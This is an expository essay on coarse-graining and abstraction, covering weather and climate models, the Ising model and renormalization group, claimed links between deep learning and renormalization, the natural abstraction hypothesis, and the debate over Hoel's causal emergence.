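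Some researchers replace only the rules of thumb. NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, calculates the movement of the air with ordinary physics and uses a neural network to estimate the effects of everything smaller than a box. A version with boxes about 150 kilometres across produced ensembles about as accurate as ECMWF's up to 15 days ahead. The researchers caution that the model does not extend to climates very different from today's.

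### One fine forecast or a thousand coarse ones

With a thousand times as much computing power, a forecasting centre could make one forecast with boxes of 900 metres, or a thousand with its present boxes of 9 kilometres. The fine grid is probably better for flash floods in the next three hours, because the position and strength of individual storms matter and are still partly predictable. For rain ten days from now, those storms are unpredictable on any grid, and the extra forecasts are more useful because they make the probabilities more precise. If an event's true probability in the model is 10 per cent, an estimate from 50 forecasts is typically off by about 4 percentage points and one from 50,000 by about 0.13, though neither corrects an error in the model itself.

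More computing power also favours simulation when conditions fall outside the range of past data, as in a much warmer climate, or when someone needs examples to learn a better summary from. A summary works better when the missing detail doesn't affect the answer, or when its effects depend only on averages. In rule 30, simulation is the only known way to compute the centre column, and a thousand times more computation reaches only about 32 times as many steps, because the work grows with the square of the number of steps.

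A climate forecast leaves out every individual storm. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, and no amount of computing is likely to change that. But July there will almost certainly be more than ten degrees Celsius warmer than January, because the sun will be higher and the days longer whichever storms occur. The seasonal average depends on conditions that all possible sequences of weather share, just as the solid blocks in rule 146 shrink whatever the cells around them do.

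## The Ising model and the renormalization group

A forecaster can predict the average temperature in July without predicting any of July's storms. Physicists have a general method, the renormalization group, for finding which quantities still matter at larger scales. A standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet that Ernst Ising analysed in the 1920s.

### Removing every second spin

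The model consists of spins in a chain or on a grid, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Only neighbours affect one another. The probability of an arrangement is

P ∝ exp(K × sum of s × s′ over all neighbouring pairs)

Each pair of spins adds the coupling K to the exponent if the two match and subtracts K if they differ. K is large when the magnet is cold. At K = 0, the spins behave like independent coin tosses.

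In a long chain with K = 1, neighbouring spins match 88 per cent of the time. Their correlation, the average of their product, is tanh K, or 0.76. Spins r places apart have a correlation of (tanh K)^r.

Now keep every second spin and sum over the possible states of the others. If a removed spin sat between spins a and b, its two states together contribute

e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b))

For K = 1, this is 7.52 if a and b match and 2 if they differ, so they are 3.76 times as likely to match as to differ. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would make matching e^(2K′) times as likely, so K′ = 0.66 gives the same odds. In general,

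tanh K′ = tanh² K

The remaining spins form a chain of the same kind with a weaker coupling, so the step can be repeated. Starting from K = 1, three steps give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. Each step is exact, so spins that were eight places apart in the original chain and are neighbours after three steps have the same correlation, 0.113, in both chains.

The original chain contains 0.53 bits per spin, or 1.05 bits per pair. One step removes one spin from each pair, and the remaining spin carries 0.74 bits. The step therefore removes half the spins but only 30 per cent of the information. The remaining spins give only probabilities for a removed spin. If its two neighbours match, it matched them 98 per cent of the time, and if they differ, it was equally likely to be up or down.

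The procedure also saves computation. A ring of 1,024 spins has about 10³⁰⁸ arrangements, but halving the number of spins nine times leaves only two. Like the pairs of cells under rule 128, the remaining spins follow a law that doesn't involve the removed ones.

Since K shrinks at every step, the spins in any chain above absolute zero look like independent coin tosses from far enough away. Such a one-dimensional magnet therefore has no overall direction.

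### Why different materials behave alike

On a square grid, the same procedure produces new kinds of interaction, because each removed spin has four neighbours and summing over it links all four. With K = 0.44 and every second spin removed in a checkerboard pattern, the coupling between nearest remaining spins is 0.27. New couplings also appear, of 0.14 between spins further apart and −0.04 among groups of four. Another round adds still more kinds of interaction, so physicists have to approximate. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff suggested replacing each block of spins with a single spin, and in 1971 Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a method of calculation, for which he won the Nobel Prize.

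The square grid has a critical coupling, K = 0.4407. Below it, repeated coarse-graining leads to spins that are as random as independent coin tosses, as in the chain. Above it, the coupling grows, and the magnet has an overall direction. At the critical value, the large-scale picture stops changing from one step to the next.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give a simple case in which one can follow every quantity. They imagine images whose probability depends on an energy with a series of terms. The term with coefficient y₀ depends on brightness, the y₁ term on how fast brightness changes from place to place, the y₂ term on how fast that change itself changes, and so on. If we replace each block of b × b pixels with a rescaled average, the coefficients become

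yᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) × yᵢ

With 2 × 2 blocks, y₀ quadruples, y₁ stays the same, y₂ falls to a quarter and y₃ to a sixteenth. After five rounds, each block covers 32 × 32 of the original pixels, and y₂ is about a thousandth of its original value. Physicists call quantities that grow under coarse-graining relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. These terms refer only to large scales, and an irrelevant quantity can matter a great deal at small ones.

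This explains why very different materials share large-scale behaviour, which physicists call universality. The difference in density between liquid and vapour vanishes as a fluid approaches its critical point, and the magnetization of a magnet whose spins point along one axis vanishes as it approaches its critical temperature. Both shrink in proportion to the distance from the critical temperature raised to the power of about 0.326, so coming ten times closer roughly halves them. Molecules and atomic magnets differ in many ways, but those differences are irrelevant in the technical sense, and only a few relevant quantities remain.

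Extra capacity helps only slowly here, because y₂ falls by a factor of four each time the scale doubles. A learner with measurements a thousand times as precise could detect the effects of y₂ over about five more doublings, or 32 times the distance. Beyond that, a model without y₂ predicts just as well.

### An exact mapping and a dispute

A deep neural network also transforms its input in successive layers, and the later ones often respond to larger features. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, argued that one type of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, corresponds exactly to a form of the renormalization group. It has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. An energy function E(v,h) gives each combination of visible and hidden values a probability, much as in the Ising model. Training adjusts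 the connections until the visible units, taken alone, follow the same distribution as the data. Engineers can then stack the machines, using the hidden units of one as the data for the next.

Kadanoff had proposed a similar procedure for magnets. It links the original spins v to new spins h through a function T(v,h), then sums over the original ones, which leaves an energy function for the new ones. Mehta and Schwab set

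T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v)

where H(v) is the energy of the original system. With this substitution, the two procedures assign the same energy to the hidden units. The coarse-graining is exact if

sum over h of e^(T(v,h)) = 1, for every v

The mapping is proven, but it holds for any Boltzmann machine, so it does little to show that training finds a good summary. Suppose the hidden units are coin tosses, independent of the visible units. The condition for an exact renormalization step is met, and the distribution of the visible units can still match the data exactly, but the hidden layer carries no information about the magnet.

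Lin and Tegmark raised a different objection. Coarse-graining can preserve the free energy, a single number that physicists calculate from the total weight of all arrangements, without preserving the probabilities. If two arrangements have weights 3 and 1, changing them to 2 and 2 leaves the total at 4 but changes the odds. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they agreed and had never claimed otherwise. Their condition must hold for each arrangement separately. In the example, the weights change by factors of 2/3 and 2, while the condition requires a factor of 1 for both. They also admitted that an equation in their 2014 paper wrongly presented this condition as equivalent to preserving the free energy. The reply settles the mathematical point, and the renormalization section of Lin and Tegmark's final version, with David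 Rolnick as a third author, no longer cites the counterexample.

Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack of machines, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on samples of a 40 × 40 Ising grid slightly above the critical temperature. Although the network had no information about which spins were neighbours, each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer. The 25 top units were enough to reconstruct the rough appearance of a sample. This is suggestive, but they had penalized connections strongly enough to stop every unit from linking to every other, which probably helped produce the blocks.

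The final version of Lin and Tegmark's paper keeps a broader criticism, which I think is the stronger one.

Renormalization starts with a decision to predict large-scale behaviour, without which no summary is better than another. They therefore compare it to supervised learning, in which someone specifies what to predict, whereas Mehta and Schwab's machines learned without labels. Renormalization in the usual sense also requires the coarse system to obey a law of the same form as the fine one.

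Photographs have no fixed interaction law of this kind. Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek found in 1994 that woodland photographs keep nearly the same contrast statistics when blocks of pixels are averaged, but telling a cat from a dog may depend on whiskers, which averaging removes. The looser idea of distilling information in stages does carry over from physics. In Lin and Tegmark's example, a satellite maps the afterglow of the Big Bang, and astronomers reduce its roughly 10¹² measurements to sky maps of 10⁹ numbers, then to a map of the afterglow with 10⁸, a list of 10⁴ that describes its ripples, and finally about ten properties of the universe. Each stage undoes one step of the process that produced the data.

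### Keeping what matters elsewhere

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, built the missing decision into the training. Their network looks at a small block of spins V and chooses hidden units H that maximize

I(H;E)

where E is the rest of the system, apart from a buffer zone around the block. A good summary of the block is thus one that gives as much information as possible about distant spins.

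With one hidden unit for a block of 2 × 2 Ising spins, the network gave all four spins equal weight, which is Kadanoff's block spin. With four hidden units, it could represent every spin, so each unit copied one spin and the network no longer summarized the block.

A harder test used the dimer model, in which short links cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one link. The right large-scale variables are quantities that behave like electric fields, rather than the links themselves. Physicists had already found these quantities through a change of variables, and the network found them from samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added pairs of strongly coupled spins that had no effect on anything else, and the network ignored them despite their regular pattern.

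They also found that machines trained in the standard way, to reproduce the data, picked out quite different features from the dimer samples. They concluded that such machines do not generally perform renormalization, contrary to earlier claims. This does not affect Mehta and Schwab's equations, but it undermines their suggestion that ordinary training recovers the physics.

Repeating the procedure on Ising grids of 128 × 128 spins reproduced the split between cold magnets, which become more ordered at each step, and warm ones, which become less ordered. It located the critical temperature to within 1 per cent and gave an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15 for the exponent that describes how fast correlations lengthen near that temperature. The exact value of the exponent is 1.

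This method is a variant of the information bottleneck, with the distant surroundings as the variable to predict. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) showed that, for systems described by a field theory, the bottleneck keeps the features that are most relevant under renormalization. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that most forms of renormalization need a ranking of the system's features in advance, usually from fine to coarse, whereas the bottleneck ranks them by how much information they carry about the chosen variable.

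The link also predicts what a learner should record at different capacities. In the square Ising grid at its critical point, the correlation between the directions of two distant spins halves when the distance grows 16-fold. The correlation between local energies, which depend on how many neighbours match, falls to 1/256 of its value over the same increase. A learner with few bits should therefore record the direction of a block, and one with more bits should add its energy.

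Claims about networks in general rest on narrower evidence. *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* (2020) reports that a trained restricted Boltzmann machine discards the finest-scale variations, as renormalization would. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) claims to prove that training achieves the same goal as renormalization for the one-dimensional Ising model. But repeated renormalization reduces the coupling to zero in every chain above absolute zero, so the proof concerns a case with no large-scale structure.

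Physicists have since used renormalization as a tool in machine learning. In 2025, Kanta Masuki and Yuto Ashida described an image generator that learns to reverse a process in which fine detail disappears before coarse structure. In research published the same year, Jessica Howard, Ro Jefferson and colleagues applied renormalization to an idealized model of very wide neural networks. They summed over the patterns that a given amount of training data could not reveal, and in simple cases these acted as extra noise on the remaining patterns. In this model, the amount of data determines the level of detail, rather than physical distance.

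### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed that something similar holds for the world in general. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, only a little of the information about any system affects things far away, so a wide variety of minds should converge on the same summaries. An astronomer can predict a planet's path by treating its star as a single point with a mass, and the same summary of the star works for any other distant object. Wentworth is interested in the hypothesis because people could understand and direct an AI more easily if it shared their concepts.

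The Ising chain with K = 1 shows how quickly information can fade with distance.

| Distance between two spins | Correlation | Bits that one gives about the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.113 | 0.0093 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.00012 |

In the chain, the information one spin gives about another falls to zero as the distance between them grows. On a square grid with K = 0.5, which is colder than the critical point, one spin still gives 0.58 bits about another however far away it is. All of this information comes from the overall direction of the magnet, because once we know whether the magnet points up or down, a spin tells us nothing more about a very distant one. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem of 2021 generalizes this contrast. When information passes through a long series of stages, each of which depends only on the one before, any information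 that is not perfectly conserved in the limit is lost.

His later work with David Lorell defines a natural latent as a hidden variable in a learner's model that meets two conditions. The separate parts of the data are independent given the variable, and the variable can be worked out from any one part. (Some versions require only that it can still be worked out when any one part is missing.) The magnet's direction nearly satisfies both conditions, because distant patches are independent once the direction is known, and the direction can be worked out from any large patch.

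In a 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners who make the same predictions with different hidden variables. Suppose one learner's variable R can be read from either of two parts of the data, and the other learner's variable M makes those parts independent. Once M is fixed, the parts are independent but still give the same R, which is possible only if R is constant. So M determines R, and the second learner's variable can be translated into the first's. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

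Natural latents do not always exist. Two neighbouring spins in the chain match 88 per cent of the time, but no quantity other than a constant can be determined with certainty from either one alone. The theorem is also weaker for a learner with a huge memory. Given a record of every spin in one half of a magnet, the two halves are independent, so the record qualifies as M. The theorem then implies only that the magnet's direction can be calculated from the record, whether or not the learner ever does so.

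### Goals and senses

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a colour camera may form the category "blue", while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera cannot. A tarantula will not acquire the concept of Bulgaria, however it is taught.

To isolate the effect of goals, the essay imagines a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black or white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, this player could store a separate instruction for each pixel, but if limited to a short program, it will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Another player, with the same senses and limits, scores points for a white rim and a black 4 × 4 square in the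 middle, so it will use the categories "rim" and "middle" instead. The essay argues that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that only the surroundings need to be similar. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts for both as their capabilities grew. On this view, the environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions. A narrow or weak agent uses some of them, and an agent that can pursue many kinds of goals needs nearly all. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge.

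Another commenter proposed putting both players on the same board. The players want opposite colours for 18 of the 36 pixels, so each has to understand the other's categories to predict what will happen to its own work. This only partly helps the hypothesis, because the categories then come from the players, not the grid.

It matters whether natural abstractions are discrete. The magnet's direction is, since it points either up or down, but colour seems not to be, as Carlsson and colleagues found many efficient vocabularies unlike any human one. The essay relays a testable suggestion that small changes in goals might change a mind's abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in abstractions would take extremely different goals. Testing this would first require a way to measure differences in goals and in abstractions.

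### Modelling the lower level directly

A learner with enormous computing power might not need natural abstractions, because it could track every atom. The defender in the comments agreed that this is possible in principle. Reasoning at the lower level is correct but takes vastly more computation or data. Reasoning from a summary is more efficient, but a bad summary gives wrong answers, so reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use natural abstractions. The hypothesis therefore applies to learners with limited resources, even if the limits are very generous.

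Whether a system could be simulated in full microscopic detail depends on its physics. A gram of iron has about 10²² atoms. Storing one up-or-down spin for each would take more than a billion terabytes, and a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps per second could update them all once in about three hours. That much storage is far beyond any existing memory, but the simulation is well within the physical limits on computation. Quantum systems are much harder to simulate on an ordinary computer. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum spins generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is roughly Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid this particular obstacle.

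To simulate the actual atoms in a piece of iron, the learner would also have to measure all of their starting states, and heat from the surroundings would keep flipping spins in ways the measurement did not cover. Without information about the starting states and the later flips, the simulation produces a typical history of the magnet, which is useful mainly for finding averages.

Defenders of the hypothesis also argue that a more capable learner would add finer levels and keep the coarse ones, as engineers still use Newton's laws although they know more accurate theories. This seems right for the magnet, because a compass needle responds to the total magnetization, so a learner that wants to predict the needle has to add up the spins even if it has stored every one. The argument is less clear for features that fade slowly instead of vanishing, such as the local energy near the critical point.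 People have little reason to track these, but a learner with more precise measurements might use them routinely.

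## A small Markov chain and the dispute over causal emergence

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed that a macro description, which groups a system's states, can have stronger causal relationships than the micro description, which lists the finest states. They called this causal emergence. If they are right, even a learner with unlimited memory and computation has a reason to keep coarse categories. A learner that tracked every atom in a magnet, for example, would then have a reason beyond convenience to keep the magnet's overall direction as a category, even though it could work out the direction from the atoms whenever it needed to.

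### Effective information

Hoel's theory measures causal relationships by intervention. An experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and observes which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the state the experimenter chose and the state that followed:

effective information = H(next state) − H(next state | chosen state)

A switch that reliably turns a bulb on or off has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial with 256 positions that each give a different brightness has 8 bits. Effective information is lower when noise makes the result of a choice uncertain. It is also lower when several states lead to the same next state, because you can't tell from the result which one was chosen.

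Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, applies this to a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. The chain has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it never moves. If the experimenter chooses all eight equally often, all eight are also equally likely to come next, so H(next state) is 3 bits. After one of the first seven, log₂ 7 or 2.81 bits of uncertainty remain, and after the eighth none does. The effective information is therefore

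3 − (7/8) × log₂ 7 = 0.54 bits

Merging the first seven states into one group gives a macro description with two states, each of which always leads to itself, so its effective information is 1 bit. With a thousand states, 999 of which mix at random, the micro description has 0.011 bits and the macro description still has 1 bit.

Hoel compares the macro description to an error-correcting code. In a smaller chain, three states move at random among themselves and the fourth never changes. A sender who uses all four as signals can attempt 2 bits per step, so a 12-bit message takes six steps, but the receiver will almost certainly get parts of it wrong. If the sender uses only two signals, one for the group of three and one for the fourth state, the message takes twelve steps and arrives without errors.

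Causal emergence does not require noise. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six logic gates, each of which turns on only if both its inputs are on. Many of the network's 64 states lead to the same next state, and its effective information is 2.43 bits, compared with 3 bits for the best grouping.

Simon DeDeo, an information theorist outside the project, told Quanta Magazine (*A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, 2017) that macro states such as beliefs are real causes, and that "a more fine-grained description would actually miss those causes."

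### Where the extra half bit comes from

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the gain "a normalization trick" in his 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. In the eight-state chain, the next state reveals only whether the system began in state 8. If the experimenter chooses all eight states equally often, the system begins in state 8 one time in eight, and observing the next state gives 0.54 bits on average. If the experimenter instead changes the mix of interventions so that state 8 has the same weight as the other seven states combined, the odds are even and the same observation gives 1 bit.

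The table gives the mutual information between the start and the next state for three ways of choosing the start.

| How the experimenter chooses the start | Eight states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each state one time in 8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| State 8 half the time, each other state one time in 14 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| State 8 half the time, state 1 the other half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions have the same value in every row. Comparing their effective information means comparing the 0.54 in the first row with the 1 in the second. The micro description reaches 1 bit whenever half the weight is on the eighth state, even if the other half is all on one other state.

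Aaronson appeals to the data processing inequality, which explains why a macro description can never win a comparison within one row. Suppose Y depends on X, and Z depends only on Y. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). Grouping the next states therefore cannot add information about the starting state, and the same argument in reverse shows that grouping the starting states cannot add information either. A poor grouping loses information. With equal weight on all eight states, merging state 8 with state 7 and putting the other six together leaves only 0.12 bits.

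Hoel's figures do not violate the inequality, because the inequality applies only when the weights stay the same. His comparison with communication channels leads to the same limit. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry under any choice of inputs, and for the eight-state chain it is 1 bit. An intervention on a group is a mixture of interventions on its members, so no grouping can exceed the capacity of the micro description. Hoel acknowledges this limit, and a later paper from the same line of work, *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021), also accepts that information cannot come from nothing. It treats emergence as the conversion of one kind of information into another.

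### Are equal weights a fair comparison?

Hoel replied to Aaronson in *a primer on causal emergence*, an essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that if the weights at the macro level had to match equal weights at the micro level, an experimenter would need to count the atoms in a light switch's "up" and "down" positions before measuring how the switch affects the bulb. Medical researchers who assign patients to two treatments do not weight the treatments by the number of molecular arrangements that could make up each one. Hoel also considers a model that leaves out one of a system's four components. Matching the interventions would mean leaving that component out of the micro description too, so it would no longer be the micro description.

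This is a fair account of how people run experiments. It shows that equal weights on "up" and "down" are a sensible choice, but not that the micro description lacks anything. Someone who can set a system's finest states can choose any weights, including those that make "up" and "down" equally likely. Hoel suggested in his paper that nature might supply inputs spread evenly over macro states. Aaronson answered that nature could just as well supply many other distributions.

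The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts effective information as a useful guide to which description to use, but denies that it measures extra causal power. Any intervention on a macro state is also an intervention on the micro states that make it up, and describing the system differently does not change it. He concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what we can know and explain, and that a being able to track every state could in principle make the same predictions from the micro level.

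Hoel also replies that the effect does not depend on effective information. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found causal emergence with all of them, so the effect is not a quirk of one formula. But they also show that the measures share a few basic ingredients, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen unrelated measures would be.

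### Merging states that behave differently

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised a separate problem, that Hoel's theory can group states that behave differently. The seven merged states in the eight-state chain behave identically, but Hoel gives another chain in which they don't. One of the seven never leads to states 6 or 7, and another leads there with probability 3/7, yet effective information is still highest, at 1 bit, when all seven form one group. Eberhardt and Lee compare such groups to total cholesterol. If one type of cholesterol protects the heart and another harms it, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on the mixture. Hoel's theory fixes the mixture by giving all members of a group equal weight, which Eberhardt and Lee consider arbitrary.

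The weights given to a Markov chain's states can determine whether merging some of them increases effective information. Consider a chain with three states. State 3 always stays put, while states 1 and 2 each stay put 70 per cent of the time and otherwise move to the other. With equal weights on the states, the three-state description has 0.997 bits of effective information, and merging states 1 and 2 raises it to 1 bit. By the theory's criterion, the merged description is therefore better, although it discards a real difference between states 1 and 2. If the experimenter instead chooses state 3 about 48 per cent of the time and each of the others 26 per cent, the three-state description carries 1.06 bits, more than the 1-bit maximum for any two-group description.

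The recommended groups can also depend on how often someone looks at the system. Suppose that a system in state 1 or state 2 stays there 80 per cent of the time at each step. Over one step, the three separate states have 1.10 bits of effective information, and the theory keeps them separate. Over two steps, a system that starts in state 1 ends there 68 per cent of the time, effective information falls to 0.98 bits, and the theory merges states 1 and 2. Eberhardt and Lee argue that grouping the states and then running the system should give the same result as running it and then grouping. The exact summaries of cellular automata meet a condition of this kind, but groups chosen by effective information usually do not.

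### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, changes both the measure and what it compares. He starts from two properties of a cause. It is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect does not occur without it. Their generalizations are determinism, which is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity, which is high when different states have different successors. The new score is

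determinism + specificity − 1

This equals the old effective information divided by log₂ of the number of states. The eight-state chain scores 0.18 and the two-state chain formed by its groups scores 1, so the gain is 0.82.

Some systems that show no emergence under the old theory do show it under the revised one. Suppose eight states are split into two sets of four, and the system moves at random within the set it starts in. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight-state description and the two-group description, but the new score rises from 1/3 to 1 when the states are grouped. Equal weights on the eight states give equal weights on the two groups here, so Aaronson's complaint about mismatched weights does not apply. Hoel says that gains can appear even when the weights at both levels come from how often the system visits each state.

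But the learner gets 1 bit either way. The score rises because that bit is now divided by 1 instead of 3. The score measures how fully a description uses the distinctions it makes, which is reasonable to want from an explanation, but a learner with enough memory loses nothing by making five or six distinctions it doesn't use.

Hoel now follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones, merging states step by step, instead of looking for one best level. He credits each level with the improvement it brings and measures a system's emergent complexity by how evenly these improvements are spread along the path. Of two similar eight-state systems, the one with useful structure at intermediate levels scored 2.07 bits and the one without it scored 1.67. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the analysis from one path to the whole network of possible groupings.

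Finding the best path takes a lot of computation because eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and twenty in about 50 trillion. Jiang Zhang and colleagues proposed a shortcut based on reversibility, or how well one can recover a system's past from its present. They compute the singular values of the table of transition probabilities, which measure how strongly each independent pattern in the states survives a step. For the eight-state chain, two of these values are 1 and six are 0. This indicates, without testing any grouping, that two groups are enough. For a chain that only shuffles its states, all eight values are 1, and merging brings no gain. Hoel adapted the method for his revised theory.

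### Information held jointly by the parts

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, define causal emergence by whether a feature of the whole system predicts the system's future in a way that the parts, taken separately, do not. This definition does not involve grouping states.

The simplest example from Rosas and colleagues uses parity, which is whether the number of parts that are on is odd or even. Suppose a machine tosses ten coins at every step, and nine times in ten the number of heads has the same parity as on the previous toss. Seeing only nine of the coins gives no information about the next toss, while seeing all ten gives 0.53 bits. In a variation, the parity of all the parts determines the next state of one particular part, which they call downward causation.

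The definition is compatible with the data processing inequality because it requires that a feature add nothing once the state of the whole system is known. Parity gives new information to someone who studies the coins one at a time, but a learner that sees all ten can compute it.

To test for emergence in data, they take the information a feature gives about its own future and subtract the information each part gives about that future. For the coins, the result is 0.53, because each of the ten coins gives zero information. A positive result shows emergence, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because information that several parts share is subtracted several times. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, the tests detected emergence in collisions between moving patterns in the Game of Life (a cellular automaton), in a simulated flock of birds, and in how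 recordings from the cortex represent movement.

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies a related measure of causal emergence to agents trained by reinforcement learning. It reports that the measure rose along with the agents' long-term reward, but not their short-term reward. This correlation does not establish that the agents rely on a coarse description, or that raising the measure would improve them.

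### Macro levels closed in themselves

Software gives a different reason to care about macro descriptions. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on what any single electron does. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for natural systems with levels like this and distinguish three ways a level can be closed.

A level has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the full micro past does:

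I(micro past; macro future | macro past) = 0

A level has causal closure if interventions on its macro variables are enough to guarantee particular macro outcomes. Rosas and colleagues define computational closure using the ε-machine, which groups histories that lead to the same forecast. The result is the coarsest summary that keeps all the predictive information, much like the information bottleneck at its most accurate. A level has computational closure if its ε-machine can be built by merging states of the micro level's ε-machine. The review *Emergence* (2025) notes that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and stricter than computational closure.

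The two groups in the eight-state chain are closed because, once we know that the system is among the first seven states, knowing which one doesn't help predict its next group. Merging states 7 and 8 breaks closure, because one of them usually leaves the pair and the other never does. Closure requires only that the detail below be irrelevant to the macro level's future. Unlike effective information, it isn't used to claim that the macro level carries more information.

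Hoel objects that closure sets too low a bar. If we put all the states of a system into one group, the group predicts its own future perfectly, but we learn nothing from it. Closure shows that a description is consistent, but we need another criterion to judge whether it is worth having. Closure also doesn't account for the information that grouping discards. In the three-state chain, merging states 1 and 2 gives closed groups, although the merger hides which of the two comes next. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a stricter approach from later work, which also requires macro states to predict the micro states to a set accuracy. The seven merged states of the first chain pass this test as well as anything could, since knowing the exact state predicts the next one no better than knowing the group.

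### A learner that can track every state

The critics are right about prediction. A learner that knows the full state and its laws can always calculate what the macro description would predict, so causal emergence gives it no new information. In the three-state chain, it should keep states 1 and 2 separate, even if merging them increases effective information. In the eight-state chain, merging the seven states would neither improve nor worsen its predictions.

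Hoel's case is stronger for explanation, because predicting an event differs from identifying its cause. His example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions of all the particles in the room predict the reading, but they are a poor answer to what caused it, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. An unlimited learner could work through the alternatives and find that the reading changes when the temperature changes but not when particles trade places. It would then arrive at the category "temperature" even though it never needed the category to save memory.

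Hoel says the gains vanish if each micro state has only one possible effect and no two states share an effect. He thinks a model could meet that condition only if it covered the entire universe, and that causation would then lose its meaning, since nobody could intervene from outside. For any smaller system, unmeasured outside influences act as noise, like the heat that flips spins in a piece of iron.

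Acting on the world also differs from predicting it. Rosas and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water but easy to warm the whole glass. A learner with unlimited memory and computation could still have only coarse means of intervening. It would then need to know which macro changes reliably bring about which macro results, and at levels with causal closure this knowledge holds regardless of the molecular details.
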